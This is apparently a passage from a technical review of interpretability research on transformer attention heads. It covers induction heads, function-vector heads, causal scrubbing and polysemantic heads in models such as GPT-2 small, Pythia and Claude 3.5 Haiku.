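Using several tests together reduces the error that comes from relying on ablation alone. Comparing a head's direct and total effects exposes self-repair that you would miss by looking at either one alone, and a second form of ablation can reveal damage caused by the replacement value. Wang and colleagues' label for the name movers is more secure because they also checked the heads' weights, and backup heads can't interfere with a calculation on the weights.

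But the tests must be able to fail for different reasons. L0H0 in Qwen passed the ablation and repair tests as part of a set with readable task information, and these results would also fit a head that only keeps a question's context available. More evidence of the same kind would have made the label look better without making it more accurate. To rule out the simplest version of the claim, Quirke had to move the activation into another prompt and compare the result with a control that would succeed if the claim were false.

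## Induction heads: several behaviours under one label

"Induction head" is the best-known role label. Researchers use it for heads that match on different things and copy different things, even though it has an exact rule and they have traced how a pair of heads carries out that rule in small models. They also disagree about how much these heads contribute to a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

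### The rule and the two heads behind it

Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared side by side in training. It can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared how well models predict the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads form. The later models did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

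In the "cat sat" example, a previous-token head and an induction head carried out this rule together, and their weight matrices show why the match succeeds. Some models split "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has now reached the second "urs". The tokens "urs" and "ley" enter the residual stream as the vectors $e_\text{urs}$ and $e_\text{ley}$.

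The previous-token head has already added $W_{OV}^\text{prev}\, e_\text{urs}$ to the stream at "ley". Apart from a scaling factor, the induction head's score for that position is therefore

$$e_\text{urs}^\top W_{QK}^\text{ind}\left(e_\text{ley} + W_{OV}^\text{prev}\, e_\text{urs}\right).$$

The second part of that score is $e_\text{urs}^\top \left(W_{QK}^\text{ind} W_{OV}^\text{prev}\right) e_\text{urs}$. If training has made the product in brackets give high values when the same token is on both sides, this part is large, and softmax puts most of the attention on "ley", which the OV circuit then copies.

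Without the earlier head, the position of "ley" would hold nothing about "urs". This is why a standard one-layer transformer can't learn the rule.

### What the induction score measures

Few researchers check those matrices in a large model. They usually run the model on a random sequence that occurs twice and compute an induction score, also called a prefix-matching score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens and averages one attention weight for each token of the second copy except the last:

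$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}.$$

Each term is the attention from the $k$-th token of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. With five tokens, the input would be A B C D E A B C D E. The second A is at position 6, so its term is the attention from position 6 to position 2, which holds the first B. A head that always attended to the token after the earlier copy would score 1.

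The score covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition because it doesn't measure whether the head copies what it attends to. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, acknowledge this and call the heads they select "behavioural" induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, they found that about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, with some as high as 0.98, but the scale has no built-in cutoff for calling a head an induction head.

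The high-scoring heads also don't account for all of a model's copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) sorts heads into communities using only the model's weights. Ablating the community with the most induction heads removed nearly all of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens. The five heads that earlier tests had identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of that advantage. The community's other heads did almost nothing on their own, so a test that removes one head at a time would have missed them.

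### Testing the mechanism itself

A head can have a high induction score without using the mechanism just described. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed a form of ablation called causal scrubbing to test that mechanism.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method in which the researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram of the parts that matter and the information each one carries. An algorithm then replaces activations in every way the hypothesis allows. A part that supposedly doesn't matter gets its activation from another input chosen at random, while a part that supposedly carries one piece of information gets its activation from an input that agrees on that piece. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's predictions should stay about as good as before. The replacements are real activations, so each part still receives typical values, which zeros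 or averages would not guarantee.

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a two-layer model without MLPs. Two of the eight heads in its second layer looked like induction heads. The measure was the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Feeding the two heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. For a hypothesis that leaves the model with loss $L$, the share recovered is therefore

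$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

The simple hypothesis makes three claims. The induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key depends only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and its value depends only on the attended token. Tested together, these claims recovered 35% of the loss, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis in several ways:

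| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also lets four first-layer heads run without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
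| Also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The version that recovers 91% is a fairly weak claim, because it lets four heads do whatever they normally do. The last version is more specific and almost as accurate. Its exceptions are cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" back to "I", skipping both.

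The simple account is nearly right about what an induction head copies. Its biggest error is in the query, which determines what the head looks for. Even the better figures are too favourable, because the researchers measured the loss only at tokens after which induction tends to help. The hypotheses recovered less over all tokens.

### Longer and looser matches

The improvement from including the last three tokens suggests that an induction head can respond more strongly when several tokens match. A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small found two induction heads in the same layer that differ in this way. Head 5.5 needs only one matching token, while head 5.1 needs a longer matching prefix, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C].

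Researchers tested the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5 by taking ordinary passages in which two or more tokens matched and altering them so that only one did. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored about 0.45. Head 5.1's contribution to the correct token's logit also jumped once the matching prefix reached two tokens, but head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. The usual induction score is measured on long repeated sequences, where almost every position has a long matching prefix, so it can't separate the two heads well.

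In larger models, the matched tokens need not be the same. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduce an interactive tool for exploring a head's attention patterns on ordinary text and the features that produce them. They found that in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or its opposite, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The induction score misses these matches because it compares only tokens.

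One of these heads matches rhymes. If one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't appeared before, so literal induction would have nothing to match.

To see why the head attends there, Luger and colleagues split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream at the current position is roughly a sum of features $\sum_a s_a f_a$, and the stream at the earlier position is roughly $\sum_b t_b g_b$, then the score before scaling is

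$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} s_a t_b\, f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b.$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are directions, and $s_a$ and $t_b$ are how strongly each is present. Each term shows how much one feature at "gleam" and one feature at the earlier line break together raise or lower the attention between those two positions. In literal induction, the largest term pairs "the current token is X" with "this token comes after X". In the rhyme head, it pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound.

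This head differs from a literal induction head only in that it matches sounds. Its OV circuit copies in the usual way, with the feature for a line break at the attended position leading to a feature that makes the model more likely to output a line break. This account comes from the largest terms on an example with very strong attention, so weaker matches could involve other features.

### Copying tokens and copying words

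Induction heads can also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. A model could copy "waxwing" by fetching the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing" one at a time, or by fetching the meaning of the whole word at once.

To find concept heads, researchers used prompts in which a random sequence ends with a multi-token name or phrase and then starts to repeat. They took a head's output from just before the second occurrence of the name and patched it into a prompt where the name had not appeared earlier. If this raised the probability of the name's *second* token, the head probably carried information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

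In the four models studied, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rankings of token heads and concept heads had little overlap, and the scores were uncorrelated. Their attention patterns also differed. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to the final piece, "ane".

Ablation then separated the two routes in Llama-2-7B. Without its top token heads, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still translate words and supply synonyms. Removing its top concept heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect literal copying. The model could copy lists of ordinary English words after either ablation. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8B, after the same ablation, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

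Patching also gave some evidence that concept heads carry meanings. When Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese.

The division between token heads and concept heads is imperfect. The ablation results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the two routes were harder to separate when every word was a single token. In Llama-2-7B, head 11.2 ranked third for copying tokens but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept.

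### The claim about in-context learning

Induction heads became famous largely because of a claim about in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers measure this ability in two ways. A few-shot test gives the model several worked examples of a task and then a new case. Olsson and colleagues instead compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. If the loss is lower at the 500th token, the model is benefiting from the extra context.

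In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their hypothesis covered literal copying and also looser completions of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B.

Much of the evidence came from the timing. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the models' improvement from token 50 to token 500 jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

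$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1},$$

with $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1. This does the work of the previous-token head. One-layer models now learned from context as well, and deeper models did so earlier in training.

In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations and called their case circumstantial. They also pointed out that the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning might have a common cause. The models might have learned to combine heads across layers when the induction heads formed, which would help many mechanisms besides induction.

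### Function-vector heads

A rival explanation relies on function vectors, directions that can carry a task, such as giving opposites, from one prompt to another. Function-vector heads write these vectors. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They identified function-vector heads by intervention. First they averaged a head's output over correct prompts for a task, which gives $\bar{a}$. Then they shuffled the labels of the worked examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The function-vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

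$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

Ablation experiments can mislead here, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without controlling for this overlap, few-shot accuracy dropped more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, the drop in models above a billion parameters was about the same as for random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.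 The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result depended on the measure of in-context learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the improvement from token 50 to token 500 more than ablating function-vector heads did. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

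### How heads change during training

In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

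There are two proposed explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall during training as they become function-vector heads. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a head learn the more complex function-vector mechanism and then disappears. Alternatively, these heads may do both, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided. The second explanation fits poorly with the damage from ablating function-vector heads that have low induction scores. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Under either explanation, a head can lose its label during training, so the label applies to a head only at a particular checkpoint.

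### Evidence on both sides

Crosbie and Shutova, by contrast, had concluded that induction heads were important for few-shot learning. One of their tasks was to decide whether four letters followed a repeating pattern, with "Foo" and "Bar" as the labels. Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 59.7%, close to chance, while ablating random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%.

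Yin and Steinhardt would attribute at least some of that drop to function-vector heads among the ablated ones. However, Crosbie and Shutova also ran a narrower test that left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as with full ablation, so the induction pattern seems to matter on this task, whatever else those heads do. Blocking the pattern only in heads with low function-vector scores would be a good way to separate the two explanations.

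Studies from 2026 mostly support the split between the two measures. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models with about 3 billion parameters or the equivalent depth. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more, and ablating induction heads harmed the token-loss measure more.

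How much a model depends on induction heads is partly a result of how it was built. The grown and looped models depended on them more than the ordinary one did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads traced back to two heads in the early four-layer version.

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows that an ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. Experiments that intervene during training can test whether it did. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads made in-context learning worse and that encouraging their formation improved it. This supports the 2022 causal claim, but only when in-context learning is measured by token loss.

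"Function-vector head" is also a coarse label. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) examined candidate heads in three Pythia models on tasks where the model must infer a rule from four examples. Some heads supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

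In one combination, removing the supporting group lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing group raised them by 0.29, and removing both had almost no effect. An experimenter who ablated all the candidates at once would have concluded that they did nothing. The roles also depended on the task. One group suppressed correct answers on a rule task but supported them when the task was to give opposites.

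### One operation on different features

Luger and colleagues defend the broader use of "induction head" by describing loose matching as induction on features. In their view, all the variants have the same structure. The induction head matches a feature at the current position with one that an earlier head recorded at a previous position, then copies what it finds there. The match can be on a single token, several tokens or a sound.

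The best evidence for this view comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). It studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with made-up words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the position of its label. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers match its class to the recorded classes and copy the corresponding label. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

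They also tested what the heads were matching by replacing one example sentence while keeping its label. A sentence of the other class lowered the model's preference for the correct label by 2.87 nats, mainly through the keys. A different sentence of the same class and length changed the preference by only 0.08 nats. When they swapped the labels instead, the effect came through the values. Keys and values have the same roles in literal induction, except that the heads match a token instead of the class of a sentence.

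The result also complicates the dispute over few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt ranked induction heads by their attention on random tokens, which have no classes to match. A head that matches sentences by class could score low on that test and remain active when "induction heads" are ablated. If some function-vector heads work this way, part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define induction.

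The drawback of the broad definition is that many heads attend to something relevant and copy it. The name movers in the indirect-object circuit would nearly qualify. Not all function-vector heads fit the pattern. Feucht and colleagues found that the top-ranked concept head in each of their two Llama models was also the top function-vector head, but patching the two groups had different effects. Patching the outputs of concept heads changed which word the model translated, while patching the outputs of function-vector heads changed the language it translated into.

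"Induction head" loosely describes the rhyme head and the class-matching heads. The label correctly describes the copying but does not specify what has to match, which is also where the simple two-head account did worst under causal scrubbing. Someone who knew only the literal rule would expect the rhyme head to find no match at "gleam".

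## Heads that do several unrelated jobs

The rhyme head and the literal induction heads share a structure, so a broad enough label covers them all. Other heads switch between jobs that seem unrelated. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps work out how wide a column of text is, and also links the two halves of years such as 1776. Researchers have documented a few of these polysemantic heads in detail. According to a survey of GPT-2 small, about 90% of its heads are polysemantic, though that estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job.

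### How one head can hold several jobs

A head's weights stay the same after training, but different inputs bring different parts of them into play. Take an invented head of the size found in GPT-2 small, where the first 20 of the 64 numbers in each query and key serve job A, the next 20 serve job B, and the rest stay close to zero. Before scaling, the attention score is a sum of two parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{r=1}^{20} q_{ir}\,k_{jr} + \sum_{r=21}^{40} q_{ir}\,k_{jr}.$$

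If the current token is irrelevant to job B, numbers 21 to 40 of its query are near zero. The second sum is then also near zero, and job A alone determines where the head attends. The OV circuit can divide in the same way, with some of the 64 value numbers carrying content for job A and others for job B. The matrix $W_O$ then writes the two kinds of content to different directions in the residual stream.

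In a real head, the jobs can lie along any perpendicular directions in the 64-dimensional space, not just in separate blocks of coordinates, because rotating all the queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged. Reading the coordinates one at a time would not reveal these jobs.

Sharing a head saves parameters, but the two jobs can interfere with each other because they use one attention pattern whose weights sum to one. Suppose the head can attend to 100 positions, and one of them matches job A with a score of 8 while the others score 0. That position gets a weight of 0.97. If another position matches job B with the same score, each gets only 0.49, and the head copies about half as much for each job. The OV circuit also acts on everything it can read at an attended position, whichever job drew the attention there, so it can add content for job B to the head's output during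 job A. Two jobs therefore interfere least if they rarely come up at the same token.

### Why a head is different from a neuron

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

A neuron computes one number and writes that number times a fixed vector. If its value is 3 on a passage about poetry and 3 on a passage about dice, it writes the same vector both times. Later layers can tell the two apart only by combining this neuron's output with other neurons' outputs, which Luger and colleagues point out is superposition by definition.

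A head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 independent directions. If a head does three unrelated jobs that need ten dimensions each, their outputs can stay perpendicular, so a later part of the model that reads only one job's dimensions picks up nothing from the other two. Twenty such jobs would need 200 dimensions, so their outputs would have to overlap, and the head would then be polysemantic with superposition.

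If a head's jobs occupy perpendicular directions, some rotation of its 64-dimensional space will separate them completely, but no rotation can do so if the head has so many jobs that their directions overlap.

### Three behaviours in a four-layer model

Kadem and Zheng illustrate head polysemanticity with head 1.4 of a four-layer transformer that has no MLP layers. Researchers came across the head in 2023 while tracing how the model completes docstrings, the notes in a Python program that describe a function. It acted as a loose previous-token head in one part of the prompt, spreading its attention over the last few tokens, and as an induction head in another.

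To find out what the head does elsewhere, they sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. These gave about five million rows of the attention pattern, each holding the weights from one position. They wrote rules for a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to a behaviour if it accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention.

The head most often attended to a few recent tokens. The next most common rows were those in which the head was inactive, with its attention on the markers for the start and end of a text, and those that fitted none of the rules. The unclassified rows still had structure. For two tokens that consist of a line break and some indentation, the rules failed on about 87% of rows, often because the head attended to an earlier line break with a larger indentation. The same token could also produce different patterns in different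 contexts, so the current token alone did not determine what the head would do.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses three of these behaviours. For each, they built prompts with an obvious next token and replaced the head's attention pattern at a single position with one that attends only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first | Average probability of the correct token |
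|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Making the same change at other positions had little effect. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating a polysemantic head everywhere disrupts all of its jobs at once. The researchers instead designed prompts around one behaviour and intervened at one position, so they could attribute each drop to a particular job.

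The results are strong evidence that the model relies on all three behaviours, but the researchers made little progress in explaining how the head's weights produce them. The model is also very small and has no MLP layers to do some of the work, so each head may do more jobs than it would in a normal model.

### A successor head that also completes acronyms

Head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B had a well-tested label, which head 1.4 arguably never did. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified it as the clearest example in that model of a head that moves one step along an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second".

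Gould and colleagues use a model's weights to test for successor heads. They run a token such as "Monday" through the model's first MLP layer, multiply the result by the head's OV matrix, and convert it into logits. The head passes the test for that token if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

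The test feeds the head only tokens from ordered sequences, so it can't reveal any other use. To look for other uses, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and measured how much worse the prediction became. Where the head had been helping, they sorted the cases by comparing the correct next token with the tokens the head attended to most:

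- Succession means that the correct token follows one of the five most-attended tokens in an ordered sequence.
- In the acronym cases, the correct token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most-attended word. With attention on "Defense", for example, the answer might be "OSD".
- Copying means that the correct token is itself among the five most-attended tokens.
- The greater-than cases are those where the correct token comes later in a sequence than an attended token but isn't its immediate successor, such as "third" after "first".

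Succession accounted for 38.2% of this head's total reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. The label "successor head" therefore describes the largest single part of the head's contribution, but less than half of the total.

These shares are approximate, because the sorting rules check only whether the attention and the answer fit a pattern, and some of those fits will be coincidences. Two of the categories, succession and greater-than, may also be one job. Gould and colleagues found that the head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, which would produce both. Acronyms are harder to explain this way.

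It is also surprising that these jobs share a head, because they can come up at the same token. Gould and colleagues note that a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with "Second" or with "FLC". If models shared heads only where this didn't hurt performance, we would expect the jobs that share a head never to come up at the same token.

### Line widths, years and split words

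The clearest example in a large model is a head that researchers had labelled while studying something else. In text with a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings, every line breaks before it exceeds a set number of characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Some early heads attend from one line break to a previous one and help compute the width of the line between them.

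Luger and colleagues looked at one of these line-width heads on ordinary text and found two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret". Few examples didn't fit one of the three behaviours.

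Luger and colleagues tested whether the head handles years and split words differently. Handling both could easily be a single job, since in each case the head attends from a later piece of a string to an earlier one. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it had the largest effect, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the vectors for line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters. The features that the head's weights connect most strongly to a year feature were also all about years.

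Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a hint that needs further testing, because vectors can differ along a prominent direction that doesn't affect the attention scores, and behaviours can be separate in directions that the analysis leaves out. Together with the attention patterns, though, the clusters made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not determined whether superposition is involved.

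Even the simplest of the three jobs has a limit that nobody has explained. When Luger and colleagues split the attention score for a year into pairs of features, they found that the current three-digit ending interacted with the "1" before it, which should work for every year up to 1999. But when they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had indicated a cut-off, so a correct list of a head's jobs is not enough to predict what it will do.

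The researchers chose this head because its behaviours separated cleanly, so it is a poor guide to how common such heads are. But they found it without much searching and expect there are more like it. *Explore 36,000+ Attention Heads Across 37 Models* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the same tool, so others can now look for such heads.

### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 small

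Estimating how common polysemantic heads are requires looking at every head in a model, not just the interesting ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one sparse autoencoder for each layer and used its features to work out what each head does.

Each autoencoder reads the averaged value vectors of a layer's 12 heads, joined end to end before $W_O$ acts on them. That makes $12 \times 64 = 768$ numbers. Every feature in the dictionary is therefore a direction $d_i$ with 768 entries, and it divides into 12 slices of 64, one for each head. The longer a head's slice, the more of the feature comes from that head. Kissane and colleagues define the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ as

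$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

If all 12 slices had the same length, each head would score about 0.08. If one head's slice were nine times as long as each of the other eleven, that head would score $9/20 = 0.45$.

The researchers took the ten highest-scoring features for each head. One of them then read examples of text in which each feature was active and judged whether the ten features had a common theme.

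| Judgement on the ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The 14 heads that may each do only one job include head 8.1, which seems to specialise in prepositions. In each of its ten features, the head attends to a preposition such as "with" or "from" and makes the same word more likely. All ten features of head 4.11 fit its label as a previous-token head in the indirect-object circuit, and all ten features of head 6.9 were about induction.

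The method also recovered other roles that earlier studies had described, although the person reading the features mostly didn't know which heads those studies had covered. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, had features for copying, usually of names, and some for induction. Some other heads from the indirect-object circuit had no features that matched their labels, probably because the labelled role is only a minor part of what those heads do.

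Kissane and colleagues also checked one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its top features had suggested two jobs. One was copying digits, as when "Image 2/8" earlier in a text helps to predict the "8" in "Image 5/8". The other was completing web addresses by predicting plausible characters in the random string after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a set of artificial prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. On both tasks, ablating head 10.2 raised the loss the most.

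This confirms that the head matters for both tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the head does something different in each. Random strings in web addresses also contain digits, so the head might help with both tasks by making digits and short codes more likely in general. The experiment with head 1.4 went further by replacing the attention pattern at the exact position where each behaviour occurs.

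### How far to trust the 90% figure

Kissane and colleagues put the share of polysemantic heads at about 90%, counting every head outside the first row of the table (130 of 144). Eight of these heads have only one or two exceptions and are borderline cases, because a stray feature could be a second job or an autoencoder error. Leaving them out lowers the count to 122, or 85%.

The researchers describe their result as a lower bound, and it probably misses some polysemantic heads. They read only ten features per head out of a dictionary of many thousands. They ranked the features by the length of a slice, which doesn't reflect how often a feature is active or how much it affects the output. If a head has one prominent job and several smaller ones, features for the prominent job could easily take all ten places, so ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single job.

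But a true lower bound would also require that every head judged polysemantic really is, and the method can't guarantee this. Luger and colleagues point out that autoencoders of this kind split a job that uses many output directions into many separate features. For example, the autoencoders learned hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction". A reader who knows about induction will recognize them as parts of one job. But if a head does one job that nobody has thought of yet, its ten features may look unrelated, and the head could be wrongly judged polysemantic.

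Kissane and colleagues found that all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general subject of a text and make words on that subject more likely. They classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects are unrelated, but they acknowledge that one could just as well say it has the single job of keeping track of context.

Any count of jobs has the same problem. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, classified all 16 heads of a two-layer model without MLPs. They ablated each head, found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked for patterns in those tokens. Two heads were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. They called the other 11 "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with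 gaps.

One of the multigram heads mostly matches opening and closing brackets or quotation marks, which explained 98% of the tokens that depended on it. Another helps with date ranges in news reports, "Associated Press", pairs such as "prevent … from", and "said" after a quotation. This second head has one job if it is described as storing common phrases, but dozens if each phrase is counted separately.

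A much larger count shows how much the result can depend on the choice of categories. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend as the model reads passages from four novels. After excluding attention sinks, he sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to a token 17 to 64 places back, or to an earlier copy of the current token. For the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of this attention. Just one head came close to performing a single operation, and 1,005 spread their attention widely. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 of the same heads counted as almost purely local.

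Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but his categories describe where a head attends rather than what it does. A head that always attended to the subject of a sentence would seem to run several operations, because the subject is sometimes two tokens back and sometimes thirty. The measurements also cover only attention, not its effect on the model's predictions.

A head might also help with several tasks by making the same contribution to each. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in translation models that serve different relations between words across languages and grammatical problems. The paper calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs to the residual stream share a component useful for all these tasks, though it leaves that question to later work.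 If so, a list of the tasks would overstate the number of jobs each head does.

Luger and colleagues considered whether another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, known for picking the answer in multiple-choice questions, has one job or several. Its behaviours on other text looked different at first but seemed to follow one template, and their best guess is that it has a single, broader job.

Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity appears to increase with model size. The results so far can't confirm this because researchers have used different methods and definitions of a job for each model. Larger models have more tasks to perform, but also more heads to perform them.

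Luger and colleagues propose a test that relies less on anyone's sense of which behaviours are related. For the line-width head, they would look for the weights of three new heads, one handling only line breaks, one only years and one only split words, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. The replacement heads would also have to stop responding to years after 1986. They have not yet tried the test. If it worked, it would show that the three jobs are separate in the weights as well as in the description.

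## How fully a single head can be described

A head with several unrelated functions, like the line-width head, needs several descriptions. Other heads may have one main function, and it looks possible to describe these almost completely. The best attempt so far is for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which already had a label from the indirect-object circuit but turned out to do something much more general.

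A full description of a head should predict where it attends on ordinary text and how its output changes the model's predictions there. It is much easier for a description to fit the prompts that suggested it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) named heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku after the role each played on one prompt, but warned that they didn't expect a head to play only that role on broader text.

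### Copy suppression in head 10.7

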